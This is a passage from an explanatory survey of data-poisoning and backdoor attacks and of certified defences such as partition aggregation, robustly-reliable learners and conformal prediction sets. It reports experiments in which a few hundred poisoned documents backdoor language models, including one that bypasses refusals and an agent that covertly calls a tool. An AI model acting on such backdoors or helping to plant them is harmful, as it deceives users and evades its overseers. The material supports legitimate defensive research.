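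Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack on a learner that fits all its training examples is possible if the learner's capacity for the permitted triggers is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. Capacity is zero for some linear classifiers whose ordinary data fill the whole space of possible inputs, because any shift of the boundary changes the answer for some ordinary input. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a large image network almost certainly has room for a backdoor.

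Their theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, up to a constant factor:

m ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here d is again the VC dimension, δ is the chance that the attack fails, and ε is the share of triggered inputs that may still get the correct answer. The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. Manoj and Blum conclude that a backdoor can work even when the poisoned share is vanishingly small, provided the number of poisoned examples is large enough. The formula is not useful for estimating that number in a modern network because d is enormous.

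### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also connect two defences, one that deletes enough poisoned examples to make ordinary training safe and one that learns a classifier that ignores triggers even though the poison is still in the data. They prove that a method for either task can be turned into a method for the other that tolerates somewhat less corruption. For example, a learner that tolerates 20% corruption can be turned into a filter that tolerates 10%.

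A developer who can filter out poisoned examples can then train a classifier on the remaining data. Conversely, a classifier that ignores triggers can be used to find the examples to delete, because its predictions will differ from the false labels on poisoned examples.

Dey and Islam suggest that robust training might succeed where their filters had stopped making models safer. But under Manoj and Blum's assumptions, a robust training method that solved the problem would also supply a filter that solved it. Those assumptions are strong. The defender must know the full range of possible triggers and be able to train against the worst of them, and every poisoned example must have a false label. The result therefore doesn't cover clean-label attacks, and it doesn't rule out that robust training could improve on existing filters in practice.

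### Fewer examples, stronger triggers

An attacker who poisons fewer examples may have to use a more conspicuous trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate this trade-off exactly for a very small model. The clean inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those examples by a trigger of strength α, and gives them the other class's label. The weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate is then

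- proportional to π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, and
- proportional to π^(−1/4) for a model that can also learn a feature matched to the trigger.

An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model that learns features. In both, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned fraction, so it becomes negligible as that fraction shrinks. In experiments on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a weaker trigger against networks that learned their own features than against networks with frozen features, at every poisoned fraction. This is a problem for defenders, because modern networks are accurate because they learn features.

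Poisoning more of the training data can also weaken a backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds, in another simplified model, that a larger poisoned fraction increases the response to a weak trigger but can reduce the response to a strong one.

Seddik and Seddik state their result in terms of the fraction of examples that are poisoned, while Manoj and Blum's formula depends only on the number, because their models learn differently. Manoj and Blum's learner fits every example exactly, so a large clean majority cannot outweigh the poison. Seddik and Seddik's model minimises its average error, and ordinary examples also vary in the direction of the trigger, so giving that direction more weight adds error on those examples. The more clean data there is, the more this added error counts in the average. By their formula, 20 times as much clean data would require a trigger about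 twice as strong if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

### The experiment with 250 documents

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reported what happens when only the amount of clean data grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and two universities, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

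The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each combination of settings.

An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size and amount of data, but with 100 the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard dataset. The larger model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text but showed no more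 resistance to the attack.

Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean data. The runs on half and double the data help rule this out as the whole explanation, because they change the amount of data without changing the model. However, they cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller model sizes.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When a large part of each training batch was poisoned, the model needed to see more poisoned examples before the attack worked. They suspect that the model has to be adjusted on poisoned data a certain number of times, and that concentrating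 the same number of examples in fewer batches results in fewer adjustments.

They then tested fine-tuning by teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. For b poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted the formula

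attack success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

By this formula, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. An 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000.

The formula only summarizes the runs, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. Their printed formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they taught to answer in German, gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80% success. The runs needed 50 to 90, perhaps because the printed coefficients are rounded. The required number also depends on the training settings. It fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made each training adjustment 16 times as large.

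Clean data can weaken a backdoor if it comes after the poisoned data. When all the poisoned examples came first in Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster, and 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. The researchers chose these examples to match the attack, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could do only by luck.

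### Tests and challenges in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the main finding but not the figure of 250. It studies a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use one of its software tools. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small public model, used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. That success rate became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Close to that threshold, whether the attack worked depended on the random seed.

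The poisoned share of the data also mattered in these experiments. The clean examples taught the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present, so an attacker who supplied more poisoned examples than there were clean ones could no longer conceal the attack. Because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, these runs are a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison than the runs by Souly and colleagues.

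*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result may not generalise, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. An attacker who wanted a leading model to steal data might need many more documents. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents and whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training.

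None of these experiments used an image classifier or a spam filter, but there are reasons to expect a similar pattern. A language model is a kind of classifier that chooses the next token from a fixed list. Carlini and colleagues' attack on an image model used 1,000 pictures out of 400 million, although they didn't test whether that number would change with the amount of clean data. Image classifiers also usually train on the same data many times, which gives each poisoned picture many chances to take effect. Finding the count for a particular classifier would still require experiments on it.

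Poisoning a small share of the training data can also compromise other systems. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), a controller learned to imitate recorded actions. Poisoning 2.31% of the recordings gave the attacker almost complete control whenever a trigger appeared. Otherwise, the controller performed almost normally.

### When the fraction matters and when the count does

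The SpamBayes scoring formula produces both patterns. In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised the spam score of "agenda" from 0.09 to 0.68 in an archive of 10,000 messages. In an archive ten times as large with the same mix of mail, they would raise it only to 0.23, because the word would already occur in 500 legitimate messages instead of 50. The fraction of attack messages matters here because the attacker has to outweigh those legitimate messages.

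Suppose an attacker gets 101 messages containing an otherwise unused phrase into the archive, labeled as legitimate mail. Because no other messages contain the phrase, its spam score depends on the number of planted messages, not on their share of the archive. The score is close to zero whether the archive holds 10,000 messages or 100,000.

Many attacks fall between these extremes. If the trigger is a hat, the classifier will learn from clean photographs of people in hats that a hat doesn't mean "cat". The attacker then needs enough poisoned examples to outweigh those photographs, but not the millions that contain no hats. The most useful comparison is probably between the number of poisoned examples and the number of clean ones that bear on the same inputs. Reporting the poisoned examples as a percentage of the whole dataset can hide this ratio.

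A developer can protect overall accuracy by collecting more clean data, as long as the attacker's contribution doesn't grow with it. But extra clean data offers little protection against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Collecting more data from the open web also gives attackers more places to insert their examples.

For the hospital that buys 50,000 X-rays from 20 clinics, the two measures lead to different conclusions about a dishonest clinic. If the clinic provides 5% of the scans, it could force the best possible learner to make errors on only about 5% of patients. But 5% is 2,500 scans, ten times the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Limiting each clinic's share to 0.5% would still allow it 250 scans. A limit on average error cannot rule out a changed diagnosis for a particular patient, so the hospital would need a certificate for that patient's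 prediction.

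## Guarantees that hold despite some tampering

A certificate is a proof that an attacker could not have changed a particular prediction by corrupting up to a stated amount of the training data. It covers every attack within that limit, including unknown ones, whereas a detector's catch rate is measured only on attacks that researchers have tried.

### Stability and correctness

Most certificates guarantee stability, meaning that the classifier would have made the same prediction without the tampering. A stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier could ignore its training data and answer "no" whenever a doctor asks whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. No amount of tampering with that data can change its answers, so they are stable, but it misses every case of pneumonia.

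Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, use a classifier of this kind to show how little stability guarantees. They point out that the classifier meets the definition of a certified learner in Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody's *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021).

Researchers who certify stability therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that the prediction won't change within a given corruption budget. If 10% of the patients in a test set have pneumonia, a classifier that always answers "no" has a certified accuracy of 90% at every budget. Measuring certified accuracy requires known labels, and a certificate for a new patient's prediction doesn't show whether that prediction is correct.

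### A vote among models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a stability certificate that works for neural networks and covers any kind of change to the training examples. The developer follows three steps:

1. Calculate a whole number from each training example, divide it by k, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
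2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let every model vote on each new input, and choose the class with the most votes.

An example's part depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes one part and at most one vote. Assigning examples by list position wouldn't work, because one insertion could move every later example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. An unchanged part then always produces the same model.

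Suppose that 50 models examine a scan, and 31 vote "healthy", 15 vote "pneumonia" and 4 vote for other findings. The most an attacker can do with one change is turn a "healthy" vote into a "pneumonia" vote, which cuts the lead by two. The lead is 16, so eight changes produce a tie at 23 votes each. If ties go to "healthy", the prediction survives all eight. If ties go to "pneumonia", the eighth change can reverse the prediction, so the certificate covers only seven. In general,

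certificate = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the leading class and n₂ is the number for the rival, while t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. If there are several rivals, the developer calculates the result for each and takes the smallest.

Replacing an example can count as two changes, a removal and an insertion. An altered scan usually has a different pixel total, so it may move from one part to another and affect two votes. A certificate for eight insertions or removals therefore covers only four replacements, and a certificate for seven covers three. The theorem also counts a flipped label as two changes. But if the assignment ignores labels, the example stays in its part and can affect only one vote.

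The developer can calculate the certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If the prediction is the same for every dataset within eight changes of that data, and the clean dataset is one of these, then the clean dataset would have produced the same prediction.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that these certificates also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't work on models trained on clean data. If the label for a scan with a trigger is certified against eight changes to the training data, an attacker who inserted eight or fewer examples can't have changed that label. The certificate doesn't protect against the tennis ball that fools an unpoisoned ImageNet classifier, because a model trained on clean data makes the same mistake.

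### What the vote costs

A vote among k models cannot have a certificate above k/2, so a larger guarantee requires splitting the training data into more parts, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi's results follow, with accuracy in per cent. The median certificate is the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
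|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 35.64 | 55.90 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20 | 44.52 | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a majority vote among models trained on 20 images each can be correct even when some of them are wrong. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 50 parts lowered accuracy to 70%, compared with 92.57% for Dey and Islam's ordinary network trained on clean data. The median guarantee covered nine changes to the dataset of 50,000 images, whereas the FLIP attack changed 1,500 labels. Dividing the data further also reduced the guarantee, because the resulting weaker models rarely produced a large majority.

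*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a reason why certificates are so small for difficult tasks. It proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence. For example, if the learner needs 1,000 clean examples, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate roughly 50 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. Better voting schemes could then improve the guarantees by at most a constant factor, and larger gains would require learners that need less data.

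Gao and colleagues prove that learning and certification both remain possible if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, because the developer can keep adding parts of a sufficient size. If the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data and knows the test input in advance, they can push the error rate towards 100% on some tasks. This is much worse than the noise bounds on overall error, because the attacker can prepare a different attack for each input.

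The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and needs only its own part's labels for the final step. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version for this case had 89.02% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 flipped labels. On the simpler task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. These guarantees don't hold if the attacker can also alter or add images.

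### Certified results in 2026

An early improvement, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each example to train several models instead of one. More recently, researchers have questioned whether dividing the data is necessary.

Partition aggregation assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote seven to three and ties go to the leading class. An attacker has to change three votes, so the usual certificate is two flips. If changing any of the leading class's seven votes takes at least 20 flips in that model's part of the training data, the attacker needs at least 60, and the certificate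 rises to 59.

One way to find how many label flips a model can withstand uses an equivalence between extremely wide neural networks and simpler methods that add up contributions from the training examples. In the simplest case, with two classes, each training label pushes the score for a new input up or down by a fixed amount. Suppose five labels support the prediction with weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and one opposes it with a weight of 2. The total is 7. Flipping the label with weight 3 lowers the total by 6, to 1, and flipping one with weight 2 then lowers it to −3, which changes the prediction. The smallest successful attack therefore takes two flips, so the prediction is certified to withstand any single flip.

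On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues got a median certificate of 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000, so the paper claims a 26.5% improvement with a hundredth of the parts. Both figures are below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi reported in 2020, so the improvement applies to the particular models they chose. The result for undivided data is probably more important. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas a vote among 1,000 models can't certify more than 500. In several of the paper's comparisons, a single model had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind.

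These guarantees cover only labels, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though they become more accurate for real networks as width increases. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method that certifies every stable prediction and no vulnerable ones without changing standard training. The method may not scale well. Mohgaonkar and colleagues write that an earlier certificate based on mixed-integer programming, a way of searching over yes-or-no choices, was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

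Other methods train models on random samples instead of fixed parts. Suppose 50 of 50,000 examples are poisoned and each model learns from 100 examples drawn at random. The chance that a sample contains no poison is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the poison can affect at most about 9.5% of the models that the developer might train. If 60% of those models vote for one class and 30% for the next, the worst result is 50.5% against 39.5%, and the prediction stays the same. Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so developers estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

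*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) extended this approach by also adding random noise to the examples. The noise obscures small changes, which allows certificates against attackers who can alter examples only slightly. The framework describes an attacker by four limits: the number of altered examples and the size of the change to each example's input, to its label, and to the test input. A certificate against faint changes to 100 images does not necessarily cover the complete replacement of one. The framework also assumes that the attacker replaces examples and never inserts or deletes any, so it does not cover a supplier who sends extra scans.

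Dividing the data reduces accuracy most when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. With the labels divided into 100 parts, accuracy on one collection fell to just over 20%. A better training method restored it to between 70% and 80%. But if the attacker can change both labels and links, the method can use only about ten parts, and it certifies almost nothing against even one change.

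### Predictions that are certain to be correct

Balcan and colleagues' robustly-reliable learner gives each new input a label and a corruption budget. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to a set of rules chosen in advance and the attacker has corrupted no more of the training data than the budget allows. Where the learner can't give such a guarantee, it abstains.

The true rule labels every honest example correctly, so it disagrees with the observed data on at most b examples, where b is the budget. The learner considers every rule in the set that disagrees with at most b examples, so the true rule must be among them. If all these rules give the new input the same label, that label is correct.

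Suppose patients have a test score from 1 to 100, the training data contain one patient with each score, and the true rule is to treat everyone at or above some threshold. The observed labels are "no" up to 50 and "yes" from 51. A threshold of 51 fits all of them, and each step away from 51 adds one mismatched label. If the attacker corrupted at most 5 labels, the true threshold is between 46 and 56. All of these thresholds give "no" for scores up to 45 and "yes" for scores from 56, so those predictions are correct. The learner abstains on scores from 46 to 55, because the possible thresholds give different answers for them.

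The guarantee is stronger further from the boundary. A patient with a score of 40 would belong in the "yes" group only if the threshold were 40 or lower, which would contradict at least 11 observed labels. The "no" therefore holds even if up to 10 labels are corrupted.

An attacker within the budget can't make the learner guarantee a wrong answer, but can make it abstain. If the true threshold is 51, changing the labels of patients 51 to 55 to "no" moves the apparent threshold to 56, and the learner abstains on scores from 51 to 60. By choosing which labels to change, the attacker can force it to abstain on any score from 41 to 60. Balcan and colleagues prove that, whatever the learner, an attacker with a budget of η can prevent a guarantee on any input where the true rule disagrees with another rule that matches it on all but a fraction 2η of the examples.

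How often the learner abstains depends on the task. For rules that divide a ball of evenly spread points with a flat boundary through its centre, Balcan and colleagues give a lower limit on the share of inputs with a guarantee:

share ≥ 1 − π√d · (2η + ε)

Here d is the number of features and ε is an allowance for the limited size of the dataset. With nine features, 1% corruption and ε = 0.1%, the share is at least 80%. With 100 features it is at least 34%, and beyond about 230 features the formula gives no guarantee.

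### When a model can fit anything

The guarantee depends on choosing a small enough set of rules, but a set that is too small may leave out the true rule. For example, if some patients with low scores also need treatment, no threshold is correct, and a guaranteed answer can be wrong. Balcan and colleagues extend their results to cases where no rule in the set is perfect, but the learner can then be wrong if every rule with a low error makes the same mistake.

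Choosing a very large set causes the opposite problem. Modern neural networks can fit almost any labels, so for nearly every new input, one network that fits the training data perfectly answers "yes" and another answers "no". The learner has to abstain almost everywhere, even if it assumes that nobody tampered with the data.

In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2025) rank the possible classification rules by complexity. Given an input and a limit b on the number of poisoned examples, their learner outputs a label and two numbers, c_low and c_high. Some rule of complexity c_low gives that label and disagrees with at most b training examples. Any rule that gives a different label and also disagrees with at most b training examples has complexity at least c_high. The label is therefore correct if the attacker poisoned at most b examples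 and the true rule's complexity is below c_high.

In the example with patients' scores, a rule's complexity could be the number of times it switches between "no" and "yes" as the score rises. Suppose every pattern of switches is now possible and the budget is still 5. The rule that switches once, at 51, gives "no" for a score of 30. A rule that gives "yes" for that score and disagrees with at most 5 labels would have to switch to "yes" near 30, back to "no", and to "yes" again near 51. That is three switches, so the "no" is correct if the true rule has fewer. For a score of 48, rules with one switch can give either answer, so the learner abstains.

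A rule's complexity can also depend on the input. If a new point lies deep inside a cluster of "yes" examples, a rule that labels it "no" has to draw a boundary very close to it, and the learner can treat such a rule as complex. People usually find odd predictions suspicious for a similar reason. But the user now has to make assumptions about both how many examples the attacker poisoned and how complex the truth can be. The second assumption may rule out real exceptions, such as a patient with a rare disease.

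Both methods are also slow in general. Balcan and colleagues' basic method has to find the best rule for each possible label of each new input, which amounts to retraining the classifier every time. Blum and Saless found faster algorithms for some special cases, such as rules on a line.

### Sets of possible labels

A high probability from an ordinary classifier cannot replace a certificate, because backdoored models usually give the attacker's answer with high confidence. Conformal prediction provides a more meaningful result, a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

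To build a prediction set that includes the correct label at least 90% of the time, a developer scores the correct label of each example in a separate calibration set and picks a cut-off. The prediction set contains every label that scores at or above the cut-off. With 99 calibration examples, the cut-off can be the tenth-lowest score. A new example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its correct label scores below the cut-off at most 10% of the time.

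Poisoning the calibration set can move the cut-off, which makes the prediction sets too small or uselessly large. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, counter this by dividing the calibration set into parts and keeping only the labels that appear in enough of the resulting prediction sets. Against poisoned training data, they use votes from models trained on separate parts of the data, as Levine and Feizi do. The certificates cover attacks that remove a label from a prediction set and attacks that add one.

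On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts, over 93% of the prediction sets were guaranteed not to lose a label if an attacker poisoned four of those images, and over 87% were guaranteed not to gain one if the attacker poisoned 15. The sets stayed small despite this protection, with 0.94 labels on average. Poisoned training data were much harder to handle. With the training data split into 100 parts, the sets grew to an average of 3.18 of the ten labels, and only about 34% were guaranteed not to lose a label if the attacker poisoned four training examples. The share was about 31% if the attacker could poison three training and three calibration examples.

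Poisoning the training data does not by itself break the 90% guarantee, because the developer calibrates the finished classifier. If poisoning has made the classifier worse, calibration adjusts the cut-off and the prediction sets become larger. An attacker who knows the calibration examples can break the guarantee by making the classifier perform better on them than on new patients. The guarantee also holds only on average, over inputs like those in the calibration set. A clean calibration set contains no triggers, so the prediction sets could include the correct diagnosis for 90% of ordinary patients and omit it for every scan with a trigger.

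### Where the corruption budget comes from

All these proofs assume that the attacker corrupted at most b examples, and none of them can establish that this assumption holds. Some methods don't need b as an input. Partition aggregation reports how many changes to the training data each prediction is guaranteed to withstand, and the user decides whether that number is large enough. But a doctor who sees that a prediction is safe against eight changes still has to judge whether an attacker could have made more than eight.

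A detector that finds no tampered examples may have missed them all. For flipped labels, a developer can measure the budget by having experts recheck a random sample. If more than 392 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels were false, a random sample of 400 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. So if the experts find no errors in 400 labels, the developer can be reasonably confident that the number of flips is within Levine and Feizi's median certificate. Honest mistakes would complicate the check, since the experts would find some of those too. The check also doesn't work for clean-label attacks, because even professional annotators miss most of those images and the measured budget would be far too low.

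Records of origin are another possible basis for setting the budget. If the hospital that buys X-rays from 20 clinics wants to allow for one dishonest clinic, its budget has to cover 2,500 of its 50,000 scans. Partition aggregation would then need at least 5,000 parts, with ten scans in each, and models trained on ten scans would be nearly useless.

The hospital could instead train one model on each clinic's scans. A dishonest clinic could then change only one vote, however many scans it poisoned, and Levine and Feizi's argument would apply to clinics instead of scans. If the 20 models voted 14 to 6 and ties went to the leader, the prediction would be stable against four dishonest clinics. Each model would learn one clinic's peculiarities along with the diseases, which would probably reduce accuracy. The guarantee would also depend on accurate records of which clinic supplied each scan, and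 on nobody altering the scans after they left the clinics.
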